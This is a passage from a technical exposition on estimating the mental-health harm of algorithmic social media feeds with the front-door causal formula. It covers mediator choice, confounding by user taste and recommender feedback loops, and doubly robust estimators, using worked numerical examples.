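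Hostile posts and lost sleep are parallel mediators. When the relationships are linear, the analyst multiplies the two links along each route and adds the products. Suppose the algorithmic feed raises the chance of poor sleep by 0.25, and poor sleep raises the chance of distress by 0.20. The sleep route then contributes 0.05, which added to the 0.04 from hostile posts gives the correct total of 0.09.

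But each added mediator must also be free of confounding, and sleep probably isn't, because illness can cause both poor sleep and distress. If, partly for this reason, the probability of distress were 0.40 higher among poor sleepers than among good sleepers on the same feed, the sleep route would appear to contribute 0.10. The total would then be 0.14, which is 0.05 too high, whereas the estimate without sleep was 0.05 too low.

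If the algorithmic feed also makes people scroll further, the intended top slots and the posts on the screen form the mixed diagram. The model must then include the posts on the screen, and recording the slots as well does not remove the confounding from taste.

In the Pakistani trial, therapy improved the mothers' economic outcomes, and the original researchers suggested two mediators, a grandmother living in the home more often and a better relationship with the husband. Kwon and Roth rejected the hypothesis that either mediator alone explained the whole effect, but could not reject the hypothesis that the two together did. They warn that this does not rule out other mechanisms.

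### Summarising a feed

A feed contains hundreds of posts, so any usable mediator has to summarize them. If the summary leaves out something that affects distress and differs between feeds, the feed still has a direct path to distress, even though the recorded list included every harmful post.

Suppose each hostile post raises the chance of distress by 0.005, and the analyst records only whether exposure was heavy. As before, 60% of algorithmic-feed users and 20% of chronological-feed users have heavy exposure. Heavy exposure averages 30 hostile posts on the algorithmic feed and 20 on the chronological one, while light exposure averages 5 on both. The algorithmic feed therefore shows an average of 20 hostile posts and the chronological feed shows 8, so the true effect is 12 × 0.005 = 0.06.

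With the yes-or-no mediator, the front-door estimate is 0.04, a third less than the full effect of 0.06. Heavy exposure appears to raise distress by 0.125 on the algorithmic feed and 0.075 on the chronological one, which averages to 0.10, and 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04. The estimate is too low because it leaves out the effect of the extra hostile posts that heavily exposed people see on the algorithmic feed. Using the number of hostile posts as the mediator would recover the full effect.

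Breum and colleagues faced a similar problem in a trial of 640 infants that tested whether eating peanuts prevents peanut allergy. Their mediator was the levels of three antibody types, measured at 12, 30 and 60 months of age. They estimated that eating more peanuts lowered the risk of allergy by about 8 percentage points. They consider it likely that the whole effect passes through the immune system, but acknowledge that the antibodies may not fully capture what the immune system does. Likewise, even if all of a feed's harm comes through the posts it shows, the number of hostile posts may not capture all of that harm.

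A vector of several numbers can capture more, such as the number of hostile posts, the number of enviable ones and how high each kind ranked. The complete list of posts would leave out nothing, but overlap would fail because no two people on different feeds would have the same list.

A single score solves the overlap problem only if lists with the same score are equally harmful, whichever feed they came from. If the score is the output of a model trained to predict distress, the model may also wrongly treat posts from strangers as harmful. Only the algorithmic feed shows these posts, and it attracts people who are more distressed anyway, so the posts may predict distress without causing it. The analyst should include the chosen feed as a separate input when training the model, but leave it out of the score.

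A practical check is to start with a coarse summary of the mediator and refine it. If the estimate rises from 0.04 to 0.06 when a count replaces a yes-or-no measure, the coarse version was missing something. An unchanged estimate is encouraging, but every version may omit the same kind of content.

### What the estimate means when other routes remain

Even when full mediation fails, the front-door formula can still measure the part of the effect that runs through the mediator. Fulcher, Shpitser and colleagues (2017), in *Robust inference on population indirect causal effects*, call this part the population intervention indirect effect. In the notation used earlier, where Y(m, x) is the distress a person would have with exposure m on feed x, it is

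E[Y] − E[Y(M(0), X)]

The first term is the current rate of distress. The second is the rate if everyone kept the feed they chose but had the exposure to hostile posts they would have had on the chronological feed. The front-door formula with x = 0 gives the second term.

In the sleep example, the current rate is 0.315 and the second term is 0.295, so the indirect effect is 0.02. This is half of 0.04 because only half of users are on the algorithmic feed and would see any change. The indirect effect is how much distress would fall if a platform kept the algorithmic feed but cut its hostile posts to the chronological level. Abolishing the algorithmic feed would lower distress by 0.045, because people would also regain lost sleep, but we can't calculate that figure from the formula.

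On this reading, the ride-sharing estimate of −0.0078 can still describe the part of the effect that comes from actually sharing the car, even if authorising a shared ride directly makes people tip less, provided that matches are unconfounded.

Fulcher and colleagues name recommender systems as a suitable setting, because researchers often know or control how the system assigns recommendations. Their example is a maternal health programme in Zanzibar, where an app classified pregnant women by risk and told them how much to save for the birth. High-risk women got higher targets, and Fulcher and colleagues tested whether those targets affected what the women saved. The 4,102 women saved $14.09 on average. The estimated indirect effect was 22 cents per woman with one estimator and 14 cents with another that tolerates more errors in the statistical models. Fulcher and colleagues conclude that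 the targets had an effect, but the 95% confidence interval for the second estimate runs from −3 to 32 cents, which includes zero.

#### The conditions that remain

Fulcher and colleagues' generalised front-door criterion drops Pearl's full mediation condition but keeps his other two. It also requires that the feed not affect anything that influences both exposure and distress.

Longer sessions could easily break this last requirement, since people may lose sleep and also see more hostile posts. Suppose half of algorithmic-feed users have long sessions, which raise their chance of heavy exposure from 0.4 to 0.8 and add 0.10 to their chance of distress. The feed's effect through hostile posts is still 0.04, but the front-door estimate rises to about 0.048, because heavily exposed people are more likely to have lost sleep. The intended top slots avoid this problem if the ranker fills them before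 the session begins and does not use the length of earlier sessions.

In *Causal effects of intervening variables in settings with unmeasured confounding*, Wen, Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) raise a deeper objection to the indirect effect, which combines a person's distress on one feed with the exposure the same person would have had on another. Nobody can observe both, so identifying the effect requires an assumption that no experiment could test, even in principle. Pearl's original criterion does not need that assumption.

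Wen and colleagues solve this by redefining the intervention. They discuss a study of whether chronic pain leads to deaths through opioid prescriptions. Nobody can remove chronic pain at will, but doctors could decide whether to prescribe opioids as if the patient had none. Wen and colleagues therefore ask how that change would affect deaths. The front-door formula gives this effect even if pain also causes deaths in other ways.

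We can split a feed setting into two switches, one for which posts appear and one for everything else, such as alerts and autoplay. In the log, the switches are always both on or both off. The front-door estimate of 0.04 is then the effect of flipping only the first switch for everyone. This interpretation assumes that the first switch affects distress only through the recorded mediator, that the second doesn't affect the mediator, and that the usual no-confounding assumptions hold. A platform could check the estimate by building the two switches and randomising them separately.

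## Checking whether preferences also drive the mediator

Whether a front-door estimate measures the feed's whole effect or only the part that runs through hostile posts, it requires that user preferences affect exposure to those posts only through the choice of feed. If preferences affect exposure in any other way, the estimates of both the feed's effect on exposure and exposure's effect on harm are biased, and the result can be further from the truth than the naive estimate. Front-door studies of feeds are more likely to violate this assumption than any other, because rankers are designed to select posts according to users' preferences.

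### How taste reaches exposure

Preferences affect exposure directly when people act on them while using the feed. Someone who enjoys arguments opens the replies, watches angry videos to the end and keeps scrolling. Adjusting for these actions does not solve the problem, because the feed influences them too.

The indirect route runs through the ranker, which learns from past behaviour. In *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022) diagram this loop with true preferences affecting a user's ratings at every step, but with no arrow running straight from preferences to recommendations. The ranker has only an estimate of a person's taste, made from earlier ratings, so on this route taste affects exposure only through numbers that the platform holds.

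A field experiment on a short-video platform suggests how strong the loop can be. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign of videos in which celebrities urged people to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the videos' ranking scores for a randomly chosen group. That group's late-night use rose by 14.75% and its overall use by 2.18% during the campaign week, and the increase persisted for weeks after the boost ended. Their explanation is that the reminders revealed that people liked celebrity videos more than the recommender had estimated, and that it then showed them more. Random assignment establishes that the campaign raised later use, but the evidence for the explanation is less direct, such as changes in the kinds of video people received afterwards. If the explanation is right, a few nights of reactions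 were enough to change what people saw for weeks.

An analyst can block the indirect route from preferences to the mediator by adjusting for the ranker's recorded inputs, but this adjustment does not block the direct route. Even moderate confounding of the mediator can substantially bias the front-door estimate.

### The running example with confounded exposure

Suppose that people with a taste for conflict are 30 percentage points more likely to have heavy hostile exposure, whichever feed they use:

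P(M = 1) = 0.05 + 0.4X + 0.3U

Everything else stays as it was. The algorithmic feed still raises the chance of heavy exposure by 0.4, and heavy exposure still raises the chance of distress by 0.10, so the true effect is still 0.04. The analyst, who cannot see taste, has these four groups:

| Feed chosen | Heavy hostile exposure | Share of all users | Distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Yes | 34.5% | 0.461 |
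| Algorithmic | No | 15.5% | 0.294 |
| Chronological | Yes | 5.5% | 0.391 |
| Chronological | No | 44.5% | 0.144 |

The estimate of the first link, from feed to exposure, is now too large. The rate of heavy exposure is 0.69 − 0.11 = 0.58 higher on the algorithmic feed, but 0.18 of that difference arises because its users would see more hostile posts than other users on any feed.

The estimate of the second link is also too large. On the algorithmic feed, 87% of heavily exposed users have the taste for conflict, against 65% of the rest. On the chronological feed, the shares are 64% and 15%. Within each feed, heavily exposed users and the rest therefore no longer have the same mix of tastes. Their distress differs by 0.167 on the algorithmic feed and 0.247 on the chronological feed, an average of 0.207 instead of 0.10.

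The front-door estimate is 0.58 × 0.207 = 0.120. This removes more than half of the bias in the naive estimate of 0.238, but it is still three times the true effect because the errors in the two links compound. The estimate would be 0.058 if only the first link were wrong and 0.083 if only the second were.

The method can even produce a nonzero estimate of harm when there is none. *Bias and sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounders in linear structural equation models* (2021) points out that an unrecorded common cause of mediator and outcome can produce an apparent indirect effect even when the mediator has no effect on the outcome. If distress in the example depended only on taste, and not on hostile posts, the front-door estimate would still be 0.062.

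Confounding can also hide harm. Let U be anxiety instead of a taste for conflict, and suppose that anxious people prefer the algorithmic feed but mute hostile accounts, so that P(M = 1) = 0.35 + 0.4X − 0.3U. The true effect is again 0.04. The estimated first link shrinks to 0.22 because people on the algorithmic feed are more likely to avoid hostile posts. The estimated second link shrinks to 0.036 because heavily exposed users now tend to be calmer. The product of the two is 0.008, a fifth of the true effect.

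No other formula can recover the right answer from the same log. In *Proximal Identification and Estimation in Front-Door Causal Structures with Unobserved Confounding*, Guo, Wen and Shpitser (2026) observe that the effect is generally not identifiable when one hidden cause affects treatment, mediator and outcome. If the log included that cause, U, the front-door formula with covariates would work with U in place of W. Otherwise the analyst needs more information, such as proxies for taste, or has to settle for a range of answers from a sensitivity analysis.

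### When the front-door estimate is worse than the naive one

In the version with 0.120, the front-door estimate at least beat the naive one. This depends on how strongly taste affects the choice of feed. Suppose that 55% of people with the taste for conflict choose the algorithmic feed, against 45% of everyone else, and that taste affects exposure as before:

| Share choosing the algorithmic feed (taste for conflict, everyone else) | True effect | Naive estimate | Front-door estimate |
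|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 20% | 0.040 | 0.238 | 0.120 |
| 55%, 45% | 0.040 | 0.073 | 0.095 |

The naive estimate improves greatly because the two feeds now have similar users. The front-door estimate hardly improves because its second link compares exposed with unexposed people, who still differ in taste. If people chose feeds by tossing a coin, the naive estimate would be exactly right, but the front-door estimate would be 0.087.

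A linear model gives a general rule. Let

X = aU + e₁

M = cX + ΓU + e₂

Y = bM + dU + e₃

where U and the three error terms are independent and each has variance 1. The coefficient Γ is the direct effect of taste on exposure, which the front-door criterion requires to be zero. The true effect of X on Y is bc.

The naive estimate comes from regressing Y on X. Each extra unit of X goes with a/(1 + a²) extra units of taste, and each unit of taste adds bΓ + d to the outcome at a given X. The estimate is therefore

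naive = bc + (bΓ + d) × a/(1 + a²)

For the first front-door link, regressing M on X gives

c + Γ × a/(1 + a²)

For the second link, the regression of Y on M holds X fixed. People with the same X still vary in taste, and those with more of it have higher exposure, so the coefficient on M is

b + dΓ/(1 + a² + Γ²)

The front-door estimate is the product of these two expressions. Subtracting it from the naive estimate cancels most of the terms:

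naive − front-door = d(a − cΓ)/(1 + a² + Γ²)

If all five coefficients are positive, both estimates are too high, so the lower one is closer to the truth. The front-door estimate is lower only when

Γ < a/c

The sizes of b and d do not matter. A large a means taste strongly affects the choice of feed, which distorts the naive estimate most. A large c distorts the front-door estimate more, because the calculation multiplies any error in the second link by the feed's effect on exposure.

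An analyst cannot observe a, c or Γ, but can see which estimate is lower. If the analyst can reasonably assume that taste raises all three variables, that hostile posts do harm, and that no other route matters, the lower estimate is closer to the truth and is still an upper limit on it. In the 55–45 case, the front-door formula gives 0.095 and the naive comparison gives 0.073, so the analyst should prefer the naive estimate. This rule does not apply if taste lowers exposure, as in the example of anxious users, where the front-door estimate fell below the true effect.

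Bellemare and colleagues simulated this failure in an appendix to their ride-sharing paper, building on the work of Glynn and Kashin, who derived formulas for the bias. In their equations a, b and d are all 0.5, and the effect of X on M varies between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.5. They ran the simulation 1,000 times with values of Γ between 0 and 2. The true effect is 0.25, and their equations imply these estimates:

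| Direct effect of U on M (Γ) | Naive estimate | Front-door estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Bellemare and colleagues report that the two methods are equally biased when Γ is 1, which matches the rule, since a/c = 0.5/0.5 = 1. The exact crossing is at about 1.10 because the varying effect of X adds some outside variation to M. If the error in M has variance s instead of 1, the rule becomes Γ < s × a/c, so outside variation makes the front-door estimate more robust. At Γ = 1, the direct effect of U on M is four times its indirect effect through X, which is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

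They conclude that the front-door estimate is more reliable than the naive one when an analyst can argue that confounding of the mediator is weak. This is true in their simulation, but at Γ = 0.5 the front-door estimate is still nearly double the true effect, even though it is closer than the naive one. The value of Γ at which the front-door estimate becomes the worse of the two also depends on a, the strength of taste's effect on the treatment, which they kept at 0.5. If a were only 0.1, this would happen at about Γ = 0.2.

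Real feeds may resemble that second case. Many people never change the default, so taste may have only a modest effect on which feed they use. In the study of X's feed by Gauthier and colleagues, people who had left the default differed only moderately in age and education from those who had kept it. The ranker, by contrast, tailors exposure to each person's past behaviour. Feeds therefore tend to combine a small a with a large Γ, and in that case the front-door calculation makes the estimate worse.

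### Blocking the route through the ranker

Γ need not be large once the analyst adjusts for W. Suppose that taste reaches exposure only through a recorded input to the ranker. Let W = 1 mean that someone often clicked on combative posts before choosing a feed, and suppose that this matches the person's taste for 80% of users. The ranker and the chronological feed both respond to the clicking habit, or to the follows that go with it, and to nothing else about taste:

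P(M = 1) = 0.05 + 0.4X + 0.3W

The table compares this with the earlier case, in which taste affects exposure directly through scrolling. The true effect is 0.04 in both.

| How taste reaches exposure | Front-door, ignoring W | Front-door, adjusting for W |
|---|---|---|
| Through recorded clicks | 0.078 | 0.040 |
| Directly, through scrolling | 0.120 | 0.092 |

Adjusting for W removes all the bias in the first row, even though W measures taste poorly. Adjusting for the same W left the back-door estimate at about 0.17, but here W only has to capture the information the ranker had, and it does so exactly. In the second row, people act on their taste as they scroll, and W measures that taste only roughly, so most of the bias remains.

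Krauth and colleagues prove a similar result for recommendations and ratings. If the recommender's previous estimate of preferences is the only thing through which past behaviour affects the next recommendation, then it is enough to adjust for that estimate:

P(rating | do(recommendation)) = Σ P(rating | recommendation, estimate) P(estimate)

The sum runs over possible values of the estimate. The result is useful to an analyst inside a platform because the estimate is far smaller than the history behind it. An outsider who has the user's complete click history, but not the software's estimate, has to rely on a reconstruction that may not be close. The method was tested in simulations of ratings, where the diagram was correct by construction. In a real feed, an engineer would have to confirm that no other personal information, such as location or phone contacts, enters the ranking.

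Even with a complete record of the ranker's inputs, the analyst still needs a mediator, such as the intended top slots, that closes the direct route from treatment to outcome.

### Adjustment can use up the variation

Adjusting for the ranker's inputs can leave no comparison group. Many rankers are close to deterministic, meaning that the same inputs and the same candidate posts always produce the same list. If 10,000 users of the algorithmic feed have identical inputs and candidates, and one of them gets a hostile list, all of them do. The front-door formula requires the distress rate of similar users without heavy exposure, but this group contains no such users.

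Leaving an input out of W restores variation in the lists, but that variation may be confounded. If the analyst omits past clicks on angry posts, some people in each group will have hostile lists and others will not because they clicked on different things, so the comparison is again between people with different tastes. W has to include any input that reflects taste or anything else that affects distress. The remaining variation in the lists has to come from some other cause, and an analyst who cannot name that cause has no reason to think the variation is free of confounding.

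Krauth and colleagues run into the same difficulty. Their formula requires that every recommendation be possible for every user, whatever the estimate of that user's preferences, and they note that real systems often violate this requirement. For example, a recommender that never suggests the same item twice violates it by design. They work around the problem by using data from other times when the item could have been recommended, assuming that a recommendation has the same effect on a person's ratings whenever it arrives. This assumption is hard to believe for harm, since a hostile post may affect someone differently after three weeks of hostile posts.

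#### Exploration

Some rankers select posts partly at random, often to collect data on posts they would otherwise never show. A common design shows each candidate with probability proportional to eˢ, where s is its score. *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference* (2024) proves that if the scores are bounded, every candidate has some positive minimum chance of appearing. This satisfies overlap in principle, but the chance can be tiny. With 100 candidates and scores between −2 and 2, the lowest-scoring post might appear less than once in 5,000 draws.

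Exploration also has to be common enough to give a precise estimate. If the ranker departs from its highest-scoring list for 5% of the 10,000 users, the analyst compares 500 people with 9,500. At that rate, matching the precision of an even split would take about five times as many users.

Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, show how a platform could use this randomness. Each time the software chooses an item, the platform records the item shown, at least one item it could have shown instead, and the ratio of their probabilities. Each choice is then an experiment on one person, which they call a micro experiment. They prove that such records identify the effects of an item's features even when unrecorded traits affect both the person's preferences and which items the software considered.

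A small example shows why the probabilities are enough. Suppose that for each of 1,000 people, the software draws at random between a hostile list and a mild one. Half of these people have the taste for conflict and get the hostile list with probability 0.8. The others get it with probability 0.2. Under the distress equation from the running example, the distress rate is 0.44 among people with hostile lists and 0.16 among people with mild ones, so hostile lists seem to add 0.28. The analyst then weights each person by one divided by the probability of the list they actually got. The 400 people with a taste for conflict and a hostile list now count as 500, as do the 100 others with a hostile list. The two groups are balanced in the same way among people with mild lists. The weighted distress rates are 0.35 and 0.25, and the difference is the true effect, 0.10. This calculation doesn't require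 knowing who has the taste for conflict or which of the ranker's several thousand inputs reflect it.

The method has two limitations for studying distress. First, it works most naturally for one choice and an outcome soon afterwards, such as mood at the end of a session. A month of distress follows thousands of choices, and even 20 slots with two options each allow more than a million different lists, so the probability of any complete list is too small to make a stable weight. Second, if hostile posts tend to be longer or more political than the alternatives, the estimate includes the effects of length and political content. That is acceptable for a platform deciding whether to show fewer hostile posts, but less so for a psychologist interested in hostility itself.

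Few outside researchers could use the method now. Athey and colleagues say that platforms often store candidates they did not show, but that recording the relative probabilities "is by no means universal".

Exploration also affects later lists. In the sleep-reminder experiment, the recommender learned from each person's reaction to the random boost, so the boost's after-effects were not random. If a platform explores on Monday, Tuesday's lists depend partly on people's responses, which their tastes helped shape. The analyst has to use the random part of each day's list and update W before using the next day's list.

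#### Inventory

Even a deterministic ranker can only choose among the posts that exist when someone opens the app. Two people with the same inputs may open it ten minutes apart, and a combative account they both follow may have posted in between. Similarly, a ride-sharing match depends on whether a stranger happens to want a similar trip.

The resemblance is imperfect because the supply of posts depends on whom a person follows, which reflects taste, and on the news, which can distress people who never open the app. The analyst should therefore compare people who follow similar accounts and are observed at nearly the same time. This removes the confounding but also much of the variation in exposure. The remaining variation may average out, because someone who narrowly misses a hostile post on Monday may see one on Tuesday. Over six weeks, people with the same inputs could end up with almost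 the same exposure.

Sudden surges in traffic offer larger differences in exposure. Luo and colleagues, in their survey of causal methods for recommenders, describe how researchers used abrupt jumps in visits to a product to study the recommendations shown beside it. A jump changed how many people saw those recommendations without changing direct demand for the recommended products. A feed analyst would need a similar event that put hostile posts in front of some people and had no other effect on them. A technical change at another site that sent its traffic to certain posts might qualify, but a political scandal would not, because it would also affect people in other ways.

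#### Outages and tests

Suppose a classifier that demotes hostile posts fails for six hours at one of a platform's data centres. If the platform assigns users to data centres for technical reasons, users at the other centres form a good comparison group. If the classifier fails everywhere, the analyst has to compare different hours, and the news may differ between them. An outage that also slows the app or logs people out can annoy them directly, which would bypass the mediator. Six hours is also too short to change a month's exposure much, so outages suit studies of immediate mood better than studies that use the K6.

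Longer-lasting variation could come from the companies' own A/B tests. Athey and colleagues say large firms run thousands of these a year. If a platform cut the weight on replies for a random half of its users and kept it low for six weeks, people with the same inputs would see different amounts of hostility for reasons unrelated to their preferences. The test would change other content too, so the analyst would have to check which kinds of post became more or less common.

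The analyst should measure how much of the variation in exposure the known random causes explain. If exposure varies widely among people with the same W, and these causes account for only a tenth of that variation, the rest comes from something the analyst has not identified. The front-door formula uses all of the variation, including the unidentified part.

### Confounders that the feed itself creates

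The hidden common causes of exposure and distress discussed so far existed before anyone chose a feed, but the feed can also create one. If the algorithmic feed lengthens sessions, time in the app can affect both exposure (the mediator) and distress (the outcome).

Statisticians call such a variable a recanting witness. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) explains the name by its place on two conflicting paths from treatment to outcome, one through the mediator and one around it. With L for long sessions, they are

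X → L → M → Y and X → L → Y

The second path violates full mediation. Together, the two paths violate the third front-door condition, because L opens a path between M and Y that does not pass through X. Bellemare and colleagues note that their version of this condition rules out recanting witnesses.

Even when L is recorded, it cannot be treated as an ordinary covariate. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) gives the example of a programme that may have improved people's mental health by helping them back into work. The programme may also have changed their sense of their own competence, which could affect both employment and mental health. Adjusting for a variable like this sense of competence blocks the part of the effect that runs through it to the mediator, but leaving it out keeps the mediator and the outcome confounded, as *Inverse probability weighting-based mediation analysis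 for microbiome data* points out.

Numbers show how far apart the choices can be. Suppose that taste affects only the choice of feed and distress, and that

P(L = 1) = 0.2 + 0.4X

P(M = 1) = 0.1 + 0.2X + 0.5L

P(Y = 1) = 0.10 + 0.10M + 0.10L + 0.30U

The algorithmic feed still raises the chance of heavy exposure from 0.2 to 0.6, so its effect through hostile posts is 0.04. Long sessions add another 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04 by other routes, such as lost sleep, which makes the total effect 0.08.

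| What the analyst does with session length | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0.4 × 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Adjusts for it in both links | 0.2 × 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Adjusts for it in the second link only | 0.4 × 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Treats it as a second mediator | 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.10 | 0.08 |

Ignoring session length overestimates the effect through hostile posts and underestimates the total effect. Adjusting for it everywhere, as happens if someone adds it to W, gives half the effect through hostile posts, because the calculation leaves out the hostile posts that people see only because they stay longer. The last two methods are correct but answer different questions. An analyst needs 0.04 to judge what reducing hostile posts would achieve, and 0.08 to judge what abolishing the feed would achieve.

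These two methods work only if taste does not affect how long people stay, which is doubtful. If people with the taste for conflict are 20 percentage points more likely to have long sessions, so that P(L = 1) = 0.1 + 0.4X + 0.2U, the true effects stay the same but the estimates change. The estimate of the effect through hostile posts rises only slightly, from 0.04 to 0.046, because adjusting for session length in the second link blocks the path from taste to exposure. The estimate of the total effect rises from 0.08 to 0.130, because taste now confounds session length, which is itself a mediator. An analyst in this position can still usefully estimate the effect through hostile posts but should not estimate the harm of the whole feed.

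Using the intended top slots avoids the problem only within a single session. A long session on Monday gives the ranker more clicks to learn from, which changes Tuesday's slots, and it may also leave the person tired and unhappy on Tuesday. A study lasting weeks therefore needs the version of the front-door formula for repeated measurements, not a single calculation on six-week averages.

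## Estimating the effect from logs

Once an analyst has a defensible mediator, the remaining task is to estimate the effect statistically from the log, with an accurate margin of error.

### The procedure

1. Fix the time windows before looking at any outcomes. W might cover the four weeks before the choice of feed, X is the choice, M covers the top slots in the following weeks, and Y comes from a survey at the end. A question about today's mood fits this order better than the K6, whose 30 days overlap with the last weeks of slots.
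2. Choose W from the first window only, and keep everyone who made the choice. People who stop opening the app count as receiving no hostile slots. Dropping them would select users by behaviour that the feed may have caused.
3. Estimate P(M | X, W) and P(X | W) from everyone in the log, and E[Y | X, M, W] from those who answered the survey.
4. Apply the conditional front-door formula to each user's W, once for each feed, and average the difference across users.
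5. Compute the uncertainty of the whole calculation, because both links contain sampling error.

### A standard error for the running example

Suppose the log covers 10,000 users, all of whom answered the survey, and the analysis needs no covariates:

| Feed chosen | Heavy hostile exposure | Users | Distressed users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Yes | 3,000 | 1,320 |
| Algorithmic | No | 2,000 | 680 |
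| Chronological | Yes | 1,000 | 260 |
| Chronological | No | 4,000 | 640 |

The first link, γ, is 0.40 with a standard error of 0.0089. The second, δ, is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.0103. The delta method approximates the error of their product by asking how far a small error in each link would move it:

SE(γδ)² = δ² SE(γ)² + γ² SE(δ)²

This gives a standard error of 0.0042 for the estimated effect of 0.04, and a 95% confidence interval from 0.032 to 0.048. If both links could be close to zero, the approximation is poor and the bootstrap, which repeats the whole calculation on random resamples of users, is safer.

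About 95% of the variance comes from the second link, and nearly half of that comes from the 1,000 heavily exposed users of the chronological feed. Adding a million users who never answered a survey would only reduce the standard error to 0.0041. Surveying more people in the smallest cell would be a better use of money.

The interval does not reflect whether the front-door conditions hold. In the earlier version of the example where taste directly affected exposure, the estimate was 0.120, although the true effect was still 0.04. With 10,000 users, the standard error would be about 0.008 and the interval would run from 0.105 to 0.135. With a million users, the interval would be ten times narrower but still centred on 0.120.

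### Choosing an estimator

Using cell averages, as in the table, requires no assumptions about the shape of any relationship, but it does require enough people in every cell. Eight yes-or-no covariates would split 10,000 users into 1,024 cells, one for each combination of feed, exposure and covariates, with fewer than ten people per cell on average.

Two linear regressions can handle many more covariates. In their study of shared rides, Bellemare and colleagues fitted both equations jointly and used the delta method to get a standard error for the product of the two coefficients. The method is easy to explain and check, but it relies on the regressions having the right form, including any interactions.

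The third option suits an analyst who has many covariates and does not know the right form. It uses an influence function, which measures how much each user's record moves the estimate. Guo, Benkeser and Nabi (2023), in *Flexible Nonparametric Inference for Causal Effects under the Front-Door Model*, describe a one-step estimator of this kind, which Fulcher and colleagues had developed for simpler models. For the distress rate if everyone had feed x, it is the average over users of

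r × [Y − μ(M, X, W)] + 1(X = x)/π(x | W) × [ξ(M, W) − θ(W)] + η(X, W)

The ingredients are:

- μ(M, X, W) is the predicted distress of a user with that exposure, feed and covariates.
- π(x | W) is the predicted probability of choosing feed x, and 1(X = x) equals 1 for people who chose it and 0 for everyone else.
- r is the probability of the user's exposure on feed x, divided by its probability on the feed they actually chose.
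- ξ averages μ over both feeds, weighted by π, and θ averages ξ over the exposure expected on feed x.
- η takes μ for the user's own feed and averages it over the exposure expected on feed x.

The first term corrects errors in the outcome model and the second corrects errors in the mediator model. If the outcome model predicts the overall distress rate, 0.29, for everyone, putting it straight into the front-door formula gives an effect of zero. In the one-step estimator for the algorithmic feed, the last two terms add up to 0.29. The first term weights each heavily exposed chronological user by 0.6/0.2 = 3 and each unexposed one by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The weighted errors average 0.02, which brings the total to the correct 0.31.

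Now suppose instead that the mediator model wrongly gives everyone a 40% chance of heavy exposure, whichever feed they use:

| Model that is wrong | Effect from the formula alone | Effect from the one-step estimator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Outcome | 0 | 0.04 |
| Mediator | 0 | 0.04 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The estimator is doubly robust, meaning that in large samples it is correct if either the mediator model is correct, or both the outcome model and the model of feed choice are correct.

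A second advantage, more important in practice because no model is exactly right, is that the remaining error depends on products of the models' errors. Two models that are each off by about 0.1 therefore leave an error of the order of 0.01. This means that machine-learning models can still support a valid confidence interval, even though they often improve slowly as data accumulate. For very flexible models, Guo and colleagues recommend cross-fitting. The analyst splits users into, for example, five groups and makes predictions for each group with models trained on the other four, so that overfitting to a group's data doesn't affect the predictions for that group.

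Double robustness does not protect against failures of the front-door conditions. In the example with the confounded mediator, the estimator would still return 0.120 even if every model were perfect. Jung (2025), in *Debiased Front-Door Learners for Heterogeneous Effects*, adds that it is easy to read too much into the term even as a statistical guarantee, because a badly wrong model can still harm the estimate when overlap is also poor.

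### How the flexible estimators perform

Guo and colleagues compared the one-step estimator with targeted minimum loss-based estimation (TMLE). TMLE adjusts the fitted models until the average correction is close to zero, then puts them into the formula, whereas the one-step estimator adds the correction at the end. With suitable settings, TMLE keeps an estimated probability between 0 and 1, but the one-step estimate can fall outside that range.

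In one simulation with very weak overlap, some people had a 0.1% chance of treatment and others a 99.9% chance. With a yes-or-no mediator and 500 people, the standard deviation of the estimates across 1,000 simulated datasets was 0.078 for TMLE and 0.418 for the one-step estimator. TMLE's nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 91.2% of the time with 500 people and 94.1% with 2,000.

In another simulation, they left important interactions out of simple regression models and compared the results with those of an ensemble of machine-learning methods. Both versions used TMLE, and the mediator was continuous:

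| People | 95% intervals containing the truth, simple models | 95% intervals containing the truth, ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 85.5% | 97.0% |
| 1,000 | 74.6% | 98.2% |
| 2,000 | 60.5% | 97.9% |

More data made the simple models' intervals less reliable, because the intervals narrowed while the bias stayed the same. The ensemble did worse with a yes-or-no mediator, and its intervals contained the true value 89.7% of the time even with 2,000 people.

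Better methods can't make up for a shortage of data. Guo and colleagues applied their estimators to the Berlin study of mobile stroke units, which covered 768 patients. On a disability scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death), the estimated effect of the mobile unit was −0.079, with an interval from −0.468 to 0.311. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a benefit of nearly half a point to a harm of nearly a third of a point. The R package *fdcausal* implements Guo and colleagues' estimators.

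### Overlap and many-valued mediators

The weights r are a good diagnostic for overlap. An analyst can summarise them as an effective sample size, (Σr)²/Σr², which is roughly the number of equally weighted people who would give the same precision. For the algorithmic feed in the running example, the effective sample size is about 6,700 out of 10,000. If only 1% of chronological-feed users had heavy exposure, those 50 people would each have a weight of 60. The effective sample size would then fall to about 540, and the standard error of the effect would rise from 0.004 to 0.019.

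Analysts should inspect the weights and the predicted probabilities of each feed and exposure before looking at outcomes. Capping large weights makes an estimate more stable but adds bias, while removing people with extreme weights changes the population the estimate describes. If only the chronological feed has a sparse exposure group, estimating the effect on people who chose the algorithmic feed may be better, because that calculation doesn't use the distress rates of the 50 people. If a deterministic ranker leaves no variation in exposure among similar users, no estimator can correct for that.

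A mediator with many values, such as the number of hostile posts in each of several categories, creates a further problem. Modelling the probability of every possible combination is hard, but r needs only a ratio of probabilities. Guo and colleagues use Bayes' theorem to rewrite it:

r = [P(x | M, W) / P(X | M, W)] × [P(X | W) / P(x | W)]

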